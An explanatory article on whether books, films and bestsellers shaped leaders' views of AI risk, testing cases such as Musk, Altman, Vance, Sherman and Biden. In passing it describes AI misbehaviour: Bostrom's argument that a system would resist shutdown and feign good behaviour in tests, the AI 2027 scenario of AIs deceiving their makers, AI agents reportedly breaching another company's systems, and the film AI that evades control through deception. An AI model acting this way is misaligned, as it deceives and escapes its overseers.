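# Books, films and popular culture as influences on leaders' views of AI risk

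## How to tell whether a book or film influenced a leader

Presidents, legislators and technology executives have come across the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in books, films, documentaries and media interviews. Journalists, aides and the leaders themselves have credited these sources with changing leaders' minds, and sometimes policy. It is hard to establish whether they did, because a leader who picks up a book about dangerous machines usually has some interest in the subject already.

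AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

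Official definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly set up, uses a looser definition in its statement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which covers cases in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Both documents list the same three factors: an AI with goals that conflict with its makers' intentions, the ability to pursue those goals, and a setting that gives it the chance.

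Experts disagree about the risk from AI. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. A leader's alarm is therefore not proof of good or bad judgement, and knowing where it came from doesn't settle whether it is justified.

### Why popular sources reach officials

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the idea of losing control of machines decades ago, but few politicians meet it in the technical literature. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described meeting UK parliamentarians on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. About 80 to 85% of these parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. Members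 of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and hardly anyone on these teams had time to research AI. When García Martínez took out a few press articles, the lawmaker more often than not asked to keep them. In February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, García Martínez wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that policymakers were still "very stretched" and unlikely to look for technical papers.

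This is a campaigner's account of people who agreed to a meeting, and it concerns briefings rather than films. Still, it suggests a gap that a book or film could fill, though scientists can fill it too. On 23 September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the UN Security Council directly about uncontrolled AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

People who think popular sources matter disagree about whether their influence helps. Some think a novel or film can give a busy person a vivid grasp of a danger that no technical paper would have conveyed, and that useful concern follows. Others think these stories tie the danger to killer robots, so anyone who would rather not deal with it can dismiss it as science fiction. There is some evidence for that association. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people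 in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction, but this doesn't show whether films created the association.

It is also possible that the works change very little. A politician who has two minutes to explain an unfamiliar danger will cite a film that everyone has seen, but may have settled on a position long before. The hopeful view, the gloomy view and this one could each be right about different leaders, so each case needs to be checked separately.

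### Five tests of influence

1. Who reports it? A leader, an aide, an author with a book to sell and a campaigner with a cause all have different reasons for telling the story. President Joe Biden's reported unease after a *Mission: Impossible* film, for instance, reached the public through an aide. Going back to the original speaker also guards against headlines that claim more than the source said, as when "the president saw the film" becomes "the film changed the president's mind".

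2. What did the leader believe before? This test guards against the selection effect, the error of crediting a work with a concern that led the person to choose the work in the first place. Somebody who finishes a long book on superintelligence was probably curious or worried before opening it, and any story that ties a legislator to such a book, as with Congressman Brad Sherman of California, needs this check. The effect should be weaker where someone else made the choice: a film that the family put on, say, or a book that a colleague pressed on the leader.

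3. Does the timing fit? The work has to come before the change. That sounds too obvious to need stating, but many of these stories are anecdotes told years afterwards, when memory has had time to tidy the order of events and the speaker knows how things turned out.

4. What else was happening? Rival causes are plentiful, and since mid-2026 they have been hard to rule out. In February 2026 the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and in September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that all the conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory. A minister who saw a film in August and sounded worried in October had better reasons than the film.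 For earlier months, García Martínez pointed to sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI as outside causes of parliamentary concern.

5. What did the leader then do? A mention in a speech costs nothing. A new bill, a changed budget or an unusual question to officials costs something, and asking for one of these guards against mistaking colour for influence. The action also has to be one that the leader was not already planning.

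Failing some of these tests matters more than failing others. If the leader already held the same view, or the work came too late, the case for influence is very weak. If no action followed, the work may still have changed a belief without affecting policy. A book can also have partial influence by sharpening an existing worry or supplying the words for it. The selection effect does not rule this out, but it makes the reader's concern after the book a poor measure of what the book added.

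### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A book on a shelf | Somebody put the book there | Reading, belief and cause all remain guesses |
| An aide's remark | A close observer noticed a reaction | The aide may be guessing at motives, or improving the story for the press |
| The leader's own account | The leader wants people to think the work mattered | Memory, and the appeal of a good anecdote |
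| A dated record, such as a diary, letter or minutes | What the leader thought at a known time, ideally both before and after the work | Governments may keep it closed for decades |
| A trace in a decision | The work's content reached a bill, an order or a budget | Staff may have added the reference after the real choice |

The order is a rule of thumb. An aide who wrote down a president's words the same evening is a better witness than the president ten years later. The large difference is between recollection and a dated record, since a record can settle what the leader already believed and when things happened, which recollection tends to leave unclear.

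### Xi Jinping's bookshelf

A book on a leader's shelf is the weakest kind of evidence, and a well-known case involves Xi Jinping, the president of China. Every 31 December Xi broadcasts a New Year greeting from an office desk, and the décor gets as much attention as the words, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the world should pay attention to Xi Jinping's bookshelf* (2018). In the greeting for 2018, viewers spotted two books on AI. One was *The Master Algorithm* (2015), an introduction to machine learning for general readers by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. The other was *Augmented*, by the futurist Brett King.

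The shelf came up in the US Congress in June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy organisation, recalled watching the speech in a Pentagon office in 2018 and seeing Domingos's book "very conspicuously displayed". Beall called it "a very clear sign" that China's leadership took the issue very seriously.

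Nobody in this chain of reports could know what Xi had read, because Beall and the journalists had only seen his shelf on a screen. Some journalists nevertheless claimed more than Beall did. Within days the news site Shanghaiist described Xi as "reading texts on understanding AI", in a passage that Sinocism's *Xi's Bookshelf; Dialogue and Buttons* reproduced. By April the introduction to Der Spiegel's *Pedro Domingos on the Arms Race in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) said Xi had noted "that he'd read the book", with only the shelf as support. Joshi (2018), in *The reading list of Xi Jinping*, was more careful, pointing out that drawing conclusions from the shelf assumes Xi has read the books or means to, and raising the possibility that someone had arranged the office for the camera. Domingos had good reason to claim Xi as a reader, but he told Der Spiegel that the books were there "to send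 a message".

Any claim that Domingos's book influenced Xi's view of AI fails because Xi was already promoting AI before the book was seen on his shelf. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than $150 billion a year. In October, in a keynote speech to the party congress, Xi called for "deep integration" of AI and other advanced technologies with the economy. He returned to the theme in December at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, according to An (2018), *Xi's bookshelf illustrates goal of developing AI powerhouse*, in the state newspaper China Daily. Domingos was "not extremely surprised" to see the book there because Beijing had already announced its ambition.

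Timing can also mislead. The China Project's *Xi Jinping's New Year message* dates the broadcast to 31 December, which means it aired in 2017, so Beall either watched a recording or misremembered the year. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, but details of a story can change over seven years. It is easier to mistake the order of events for cause and effect. Chinese authorities announced a $2.1 billion AI technology park in western Beijing within days of the address, but planning for a project of that size almost certainly began well before New Year's Eve, so the timing is not good evidence that the park resulted from Xi's reading.

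Other possible causes are easy to find. By the World Economic Forum's figures, Chinese firms received 48% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% the year before, and a government could notice that without reading a book. In 2018 Xi led another Politburo study session, this one on AI, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) dates to more than a year after the State Council's plan. Leading experts lecture the Politburo at these sessions. The sessions are partly for display, since they also send signals to lower officials, but this one has a known date and a clear way for ideas to reach leaders. It is therefore better evidence of how Chinese leaders learn about AI than the bookshelf is.

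The shelf is also hard to count as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because Domingos does not believe in the danger. In 2015, the year the book came out, Domingos and a colleague suggested that fear of machines taking over was greatly exaggerated, according to *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the University of Washington's computer science department. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, published in Scientific American in September 2018, Domingos argued that AI systems are unlikely to enslave or exterminate people "because they have no will of their own". He worried a good deal more about the misuse of AI by those who control it, including authoritarian governments. If Xi did read Domingos and was persuaded, any fear he had of rogue AI would have lessened.

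The shelf does show what Xi's office was content for the public to see. The state-run China Daily then treated the two books as an illustration of national AI policy, and in April 2018 its *Understanding China* included *The Master Algorithm* in a list of ten books from Xi's shelves. Beall's inference that Beijing took AI seriously was therefore correct, although the State Council had said so plainly in its plan five months before the broadcast. The inference also concerned AI as a contest between states. Later in the same testimony, Beall described a separate race towards superintelligence, with a risk that humans lose control, but did not connect the book with it.

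If the broadcast influenced anyone's thinking, it was most likely Beall's, since he still remembered it seven years later. Even that is doubtful, because the written statement that the U.S. House of Representatives published for the same hearing describes the same two races with China and gives the same policy advice without mentioning the bookshelf.

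## Books on superintelligence and the leaders who read them

It is not known whether Xi read *The Master Algorithm*. The record is better for three works on superintelligence, because powerful readers have discussed them in public at known times. They are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the online scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), and the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). All three present human extinction as a real possibility, but their readers acted on them very differently, and one group founded an AI company.

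### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine about as able as its designers could help design a better one, which could do the same in turn, so the step from human level to something far beyond it might be short. Such a machine would not be kind just because it was intelligent, since almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Whatever its goal, a system could reach it more easily by staying switched on, keeping people from altering the goal and gathering resources, some of which people need to live. It might also behave well while it was weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Bostrom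 concluded that the makers of the first superintelligence would have to work out how to control it before building it, and that whoever built it first might gain a lasting lead. Critics doubt that the jump would be so fast, or that a real system would pursue one fixed goal so single-mindedly.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in early August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He was already worried about AI, though Bostrom may have given him better arguments. In June, some weeks before the book was published, Musk had told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies largely to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out badly, and had brought up *The Terminator* while explaining why. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI safe.

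Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reddit users that same month that he was concerned about superintelligence and didn't "understand why some people are not concerned". He named Musk as someone who shared this view. Two months later, at the Boao Forum in China, Gates recommended Bostrom's book in a conversation with Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu. It is unclear when Gates read it, so the timing test is inconclusive. His later actions suggest that he wasn't deeply concerned, or at least that other things mattered more to him. In May 2025, the blogger thezvi complained in *AI #117* that Gates had seen the danger for a long time and still hadn't moved a substantial part of his foundation's money towards addressing it.

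The book's influence is clearer in the writing of Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and described Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also repeated Bostrom's reasoning, writing that a dangerous AI need not be "the inherently evil sci-fi version" and could simply not care about people, wiping them out while using their resources for something else. In the second part, published in March, he called on governments to regulate the development of such machines.

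In May Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. In December 2015 the two became co-chairs of OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory whose founders hoped to build advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Altman's email is better evidence than any public praise for the book, because he wrote it privately and at the time. It became public only through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

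People who worry about AI often joke bitterly that a book warned of superintelligence and its readers went off to build one. The reasoning is that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, that whoever builds it first may decide how things turn out, and that the likeliest first builder can't be trusted with it, so a worried person with money should build it himself. Bostrom's book argues at length only for the premise about the first builder's power. The belief that nobody could stop AI was Altman's own, and the distrust of Google came partly from Musk's quarrels with its co-founder Larry Page, whom Musk has since accused of not taking AI safety seriously. Bostrom himself favoured collaboration instead, warning that rivals in a race would skimp on safety.

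The joke also overstates the book's influence. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that already aimed at AGI, in January 2014, half a year before *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book could at most have helped to add another competitor. In a February 2023 tweet, Altman credited a different writer, saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been publishing warnings about superintelligence online for years, "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build such systems, and he wrote the tweet more than seven years after OpenAI was founded. Still, it suggests that Bostrom's book was one of several things these leaders were reading and talking about.

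Altman has continued to warn about AI while running OpenAI. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he wrote in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that this was unacceptable. He has seen AI as dangerous for more than a decade but has not stopped building it. Critics take that as a sign that he never fully meant it, but someone who sincerely believed that others would build the technology anyway would likely do the same.

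Executives also cite novels, and these tend to make them hopeful. In 2018 Musk tweeted that Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series was fundamental to the creation of SpaceX. He has named the company's landing platforms after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people who have everything they need. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used one of these novels, *The Player of Games*, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to illustrate the good future he thinks AI could bring. These are the leaders' own statements, and they are better evidence of what the leaders like than of what shaped their views. Still, science fiction may give its readers reasons to build superintelligence.

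### *AI 2027* and the vice president

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the coming of superintelligence month by month. Kokotajlo went through the plot with the New York Times columnist Douthat (2025) in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In the scenario, AI systems become good enough to take over programming in early 2027. They then take over AI research, which speeds up AI progress, and within about a year they outdo the best people at everything. Each government fears that the other side will gain a decisive military lead, so Washington cuts red tape to help its companies go faster.

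Meanwhile, nobody can tell whether the AIs share their makers' goals. Companies grade them on how impressive their research is and add some training in honesty, but that training works only when somebody catches a lie. An AI can therefore do well by appearing honest while it pursues something else. In the autumn of 2027 researchers find signs of deception in the leading American system, and a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide what to do. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, summarises two endings, one in which the committee presses on and the machines outwit and eventually replace people, and another in which it slows down, puts safety first and people just about keep control. Kokotajlo told Douthat that the scenario was a best guess with a lot of uncertainty, and that his own estimate had already moved to 2028. Douthat accepted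 much of the scenario but doubted it would happen so fast, since even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains to build its robot factories.

JD Vance, the US vice president, brought up the scenario a few days later. Douthat interviewed him in Rome just after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV and released the conversation on 21 May as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Vance said AI might end cybersecurity, make bank accounts unsafe and interfere with communications in space. He said this worried him and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he hadn't listened to the podcast.

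Vance didn't name the paper he had read, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's interview had come out six days earlier, and both Pethokoukis and thezvi thought he meant that paper. Vance did not say that it had caused his worry, or which part had struck him. The dangers he had just listed did not include an AI deceiving its makers or escaping their control.

Douthat raised the subject of loss of control. He asked whether the US government would be capable of taking a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, and said he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario". (Skynet is the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. He added that the US government was not equipped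 to give moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

thezvi thought this far better than expected and read it as an opening bid: Vance would pause if a pause was needed and China did the same. That goes beyond what Vance said, which was a reason against pausing alone. A less generous reader could point out that fear of China is exactly what drives governments to disaster in *AI 2027*, so Vance had either missed the point or seen it and found no way round it. The truth may be duller. At a summit in March, before the scenario came out, Vance had already promoted the administration's aim that American AI should dominate the world, according to Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). He did not need Kokotajlo to tell him about a race.

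His tone had changed, though. In Paris in February 2025, he told a summit that people tend to be "too risk averse" about new technology and that AI called for the opposite (Roll Call, 2025). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). In March he said that "we shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence". Two months later he was worried about several kinds of AI disaster and unsure whether his own government could stop one. The timing suggests that *AI 2027* could have influenced him, but a change of audience could also explain the shift. The March event was held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, while in Rome he was talking at length about his faith with a conservative columnist.

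Vance's comments about jobs are the best reason to doubt that *AI 2027* persuaded him. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI takes over most work within a few years, and he told Douthat that earlier automation was no guide because AGI could also do any new job that people moved into. Vance nevertheless spoke of a "relatively slow pace of change" and cited the bank tellers who kept their jobs after the cash machine arrived. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* credited him with engaging with the subject more than President Donald Trump or most Democrats had, but pointed out that bank teller jobs peaked in 2007 and have since fallen by about half. Vance also expected truck drivers to get more sleep and higher wages, which someone who believed the paper's forecast would be unlikely to expect. He seems to have read the paper and kept his own view of how fast AI would move.

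His statements in 2026 point the same way. In September, after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, Vance told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything". Sunil reported that Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that he compared this to a Trojan horse. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) covered a similar rebuke, that companies should not make a monster and then come to the government for rules. Because the executives kept building despite their alarm, Vance could treat that alarm as a tactic.

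At the end of that month, after a White House meeting with technology leaders, Vance addressed the Skynet scenario himself. He said many Americans imagine terminators seizing the nuclear weapons, and "that's just not gonna happen", according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He also called AI in general "super intelligence", a label the administration had recently adopted, so the word in his speeches no longer means what Bostrom meant by it. Someone can reject killer robots and still fear the quieter loss of control in *AI 2027*, but the dangers Vance named instead were careless companies whose products hurt people, and hackers. He wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law before trying a "massive new regulatory regime".

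The worry about hacking is the clearest link to what Vance said in Rome, but by September 2026 the breach at Hugging Face had given him reason to worry about it without reading any scenario. His other worries were moral and economic. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* reported that in a podcast that month he found "spiritual dark energy" in some of the activity around AI companies and was uneasy about a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. Earlier in the year he had also told Air Force Academy graduates that people, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates* summarized him as saying on another occasion that the biggest AI risk was a monopolist with influence over government. At the start of December he warned students at Samford University that AI could leave Americans as little more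 than wage slaves in their own country, according to Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026).

Vance still worried about AI, but in these statements he never returned to Douthat's question about a pause, and the policy he defended was close to the one he had set out in Paris before *AI 2027* was published. If the paper influenced him in the spring of 2025, little of that influence was visible eighteen months later.

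The selection effect can also work with a text from outside the United States, as Vance's response to Pope Leo's first encyclical shows. *Magnifica Humanitas* dealt with the dangers of AI to human dignity. In *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*, Scanlon reports that Vance told NBC News in May 2026 that what he had read of it "sounds very profound", though he admitted he hadn't finished it. Vance, who is Catholic, had said a year earlier that he prayed this pope would take up AI, so his praise is very weak evidence of how the encyclical affected his views.

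### Brad Sherman and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a modern AI's goals emerge from training, and that nobody can read those goals or set them precisely. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would very probably want something its makers never intended, and it could take what it needed from people who were unable to fight back. Nobody would survive to learn from the mistake and try again. They apply this conclusion to any group that builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase from the book's website quoted by thezvi. They want governments to prevent anyone from building it.

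The title slightly overstates the authors' certainty. When a critic asked Yudkowsky whether he really put the chance of death at 100%, he replied that book titles are short and rarely include probabilities. The more serious dispute is over whether training must miss its target so badly, and whether weaker systems would fail visibly and early enough for people to correct the method.

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up the book at a congressional hearing, recommended it and said that its title told you everything. He complained that AI companies were not focused on the problem it raised. His office's page on a bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, also uses the book's title to sum up the risk, and says that Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Soares.

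In 2007, eighteen years before the book came out, Sherman said in a speech that engineered intelligence was an issue "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". That makes it harder to credit the book with his concern about AI, although he waved it at his colleagues and wrote a law with one of its authors. His recommendation of the book also implies, but doesn't prove, that he read it.

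In the speech, Sherman explained that people would use intelligent computers to create more intelligent ones in a feedback loop, which is also where Bostrom's argument starts. He said he did not know whether the result would be the murderous HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the earnest Data from *Star Trek*, or both. He also answered the common objection that a malevolent computer could do no harm while shut in a box, suggesting that somebody would give it hands in return for a good stock tip.

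Sherman's response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is almost purely a selection effect. He was likely to welcome such a book because he had been worried about AI since before either of its writers was widely known. In the speech, he credited testimony to the House Science Committee, where experts had agreed that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Films were secondary in his account, and he used HAL and Data to talk about that prospect.

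On his page about the bill, Sherman also gives several reasons unrelated to the book. He cites research published in Nature on AI models that deceive, cheat and plot murder in pursuit of a goal, as well as predictions by Altman and others that AI will overtake people within a few years. He mentions the 2023 call by Musk and others for a six-month pause. He also argues that government must do the necessary research because Silicon Valley's billionaires have no financial interest in doing it. Given these reasons and his speech eighteen years earlier, Sherman did not need the book to write the bill.

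The book may still have helped. A hardback is a good prop for a member with a few minutes on camera in a hearing, and people who will never open it can get the argument from its six-word title. The bill also benefited from a specialist's advice, but it is less certain how much the book led to that contact. Several organisations working on AI catastrophic risk had been in touch with Sherman's office in recent years, and Soares might have met him anyway.

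Sherman took the book's title and the author's help, but the book seems to have changed his mind very little on policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the building of superintelligence. On his page, Sherman says that no future pause is likely and proposes federal research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, at a cost of "a few million" dollars. The bill also reflects his own concern about machines becoming self-aware, which the book's argument does not require.

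### The readers compared

| Reader and work | Who reports it | View beforehand | Does the timing fit? | Other causes | What the reader did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, *Superintelligence* | Musk, at the time | Already worried in June 2014 | No, the worry came first | DeepMind; quarrels with Page | Funded safety research, then co-founded OpenAI |
| Gates, *Superintelligence* | Gates, at the time | Concerned by January 2015 | Unclear when he read it | Musk's warnings | Did not make AI risk a main cause of his foundation |
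| Altman, *Superintelligence* | Altman's blog | Interested in AI; earlier view of the danger unclear | Yes | Yudkowsky's writing; Google's lead | Called for regulation, then co-founded OpenAI |
| Vance, *AI 2027* | Vance, when interviewed | Told workers not to fear AI | Yes | China; faith; a different audience | Opposed a large new regulatory system |
| Sherman, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Sherman, in a hearing and on his website | Warned of the danger in 2007 | No, the concern came 18 years earlier | Expert testimony; newer research | Wrote a bill to fund research |

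Of these readers, only Altman and Vance held earlier views that a book could have changed much. The evidence of influence is stronger for Altman, because his blog post repeats Bostrom's argument as well as praising the book, and he co-founded OpenAI within the year. But his email to Musk doesn't mention Bostrom, and founding an AI lab was close to the opposite of what an author frightened of AI would want. Vance showed some concern, then defended roughly the same policy as before. Sherman, who had needed the least persuading, came closest to doing what an author might have hoped for.

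## Films about rogue AI in the White House and Congress

Brad Sherman used HAL and Data to talk about a worry he already had, and most politicians who mention films do the same. Occasionally someone reports that a film caused a politician's concern, a much stronger claim that needs better evidence. The two kinds of case are easy to confuse because both lead to news stories that link a politician to a fictional killer machine.

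The best-known claim that a film moved a leader to act on AI is about President Joe Biden. Members of Congress have mostly used films to illustrate a point.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

One weekend in 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI, one that has escaped its makers' control and acts against people. In the opening minutes, the crew of a Russian submarine fire a torpedo at an attacking vessel that the Entity has faked on their instruments, and the torpedo turns round and sinks them. Later the Entity copies the voice of one of the heroes over a radio link and sends Tom Cruise's character the wrong way. Unlike the armed robots of *The Terminator*, the Entity does much of its harm by deceiving people who trust their equipment.

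The story of the viewing comes from Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. He spoke to the Associated Press for a report published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

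Reed was partly joking, and he took it for granted that Biden was already concerned about AI, so his remark means at most that the film sharpened that concern. Reed did not say that the film changed anything in the order, or that Biden asked his staff for anything after watching it. Boak and O'Brien use the anecdote to show how hard it was for Biden to get away from AI, even on a weekend off.

They give much more space to other influences. Biden's science advisory council discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his Cabinet. He questioned technology executives, and in San Francisco that June he told a group of civil society advocates to take as long as they needed. Scientists showed him how AI could help, for example by modelling 100-year floods. Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had seen, among other things, fake images of himself and his dog. Biden had also come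 across voice cloning, which can turn just three seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation. He thought the government had acted too late on social media, and he told his chief of staff that it could not move at its normal pace on AI.

Two days later, in a Fortune article titled *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Their only evidence was Reed's remark to the Associated Press. Further down, they acknowledged that it was unclear when Biden had watched the film, that the order had been months in the making and that he was alarmed about AI beforehand. Given these caveats, the headline overstated the film's influence. Fortune had also run the Associated Press report on the Monday, in which Reed's remark was an aside about a relaxing weekend.

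### The timeline of Executive Order 14110

The White House had been working on AI for months when the film opened.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House science office publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
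| 4 April 2023 | Biden discusses AI with his science advisers; a reporter asks whether it is dangerous, and he replies that it could be |
| 4 May 2023 | Biden drops in on a meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and tells them that their work has "enormous potential and enormous danger" |
| 20 June 2023 | Biden meets researchers and advocates in San Francisco |
| 12 July 2023 | *Dead Reckoning Part One* opens in American cinemas |
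| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments, and the White House says that it is developing an executive order |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies make the same commitments |
| 26 October 2023 | Biden goes through the order with his aides in a 30-minute meeting that lasts 70 |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |

Biden's remark of 4 May is the most useful entry because it shows his view ten weeks before the film opened. The date he watched the film is missing. Presidents can sometimes get films before release, so he might have seen this one early, but even a viewing in June would have come after he spoke of "enormous danger".

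The announcement of 21 July is also evidence against the film's influence. The order was part of a programme that included the companies' commitments, which officials had been working on for weeks, so it is unlikely to have begun with the president seeing the film on its opening weekend. Apart from the film, the White House had good reason to want something to show by the date of the signing, because the European Union was finishing a law on AI and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was about to open a summit on AI safety that Vice President Kamala Harris would attend.

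### What the order contained

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Until officials set a better threshold, this applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any model then on the market had needed. NIST was to write standards for testing, and the Commerce Department was to issue guidance on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. Other parts covered privacy, civil rights, workers, the government's own use of AI and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Officials had 90 to 365 days to carry out most of this, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security.

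Very little of the order resembles the film. In *Dead Reckoning* the AI has already escaped, and governments compete to capture it and use it as a weapon. The order had no procedure for finding or shutting down an escaped AI, and large parts of it dealt with familiar harms such as fraud and discrimination.

The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, which is a fair description of the Entity, the AI in the film. But the definition listed help with biological and chemical weapons first, then automated hacking. Researchers had also been writing about deceptive AI for years, so the drafters did not need the film to think of that risk.

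The other overlap is fakery, since the Entity clones a voice and Biden worried about that sort of trick. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of false images and sounds led him to make labelling and watermarking a priority. When he signed the order, he told the audience about watching a fake video of himself and wondering when he had said such a thing. So deepfakes reportedly influenced a provision of the order, but there is no reported link from the film to any part of it.

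Judged by the five tests, Reed is a good witness. He was in the room and had no strong reason to invent the story, although he was promoting the order at the time. The selection effect is also weaker than it is for a book about superintelligence, because people mostly choose a Tom Cruise film for the stunts. The story does badly on the other tests because Biden was already worried, the rival causes are numerous and better documented, and his staff were probably preparing the action anyway.

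The film may still have affected Biden's thinking. Most of his reported examples were scams and fakes, and two hours with the Entity could have made the idea of an AI with its own aims more vivid to him. That effect would be hard to detect from outside. After Ronald Reagan saw the hacking film *WarGames* at Camp David in 1983, he put a question to his officials, but nobody has reported Biden doing the same. Comparing drafts of the order from June and August would help to settle the matter. The public can start requesting Biden's White House papers in January 2030.

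President Donald Trump revoked the order after less than fifteen months, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Some of the government bodies involved survived, including an institute for testing AI at NIST, which the Trump administration kept under a new name. Even if the film shaped the order, its effect on binding rules would have ended with Biden's presidency.

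### *The Matrix* at a House hearing

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* (1999) in his opening statement on 25 June 2025, at the hearing where Mark Beall recalled Xi's bookshelf. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, had already shown a poster of a paralysed woman who could speak again thanks to AI, another of a chatbot encouraging a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents, and a news report about a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun.

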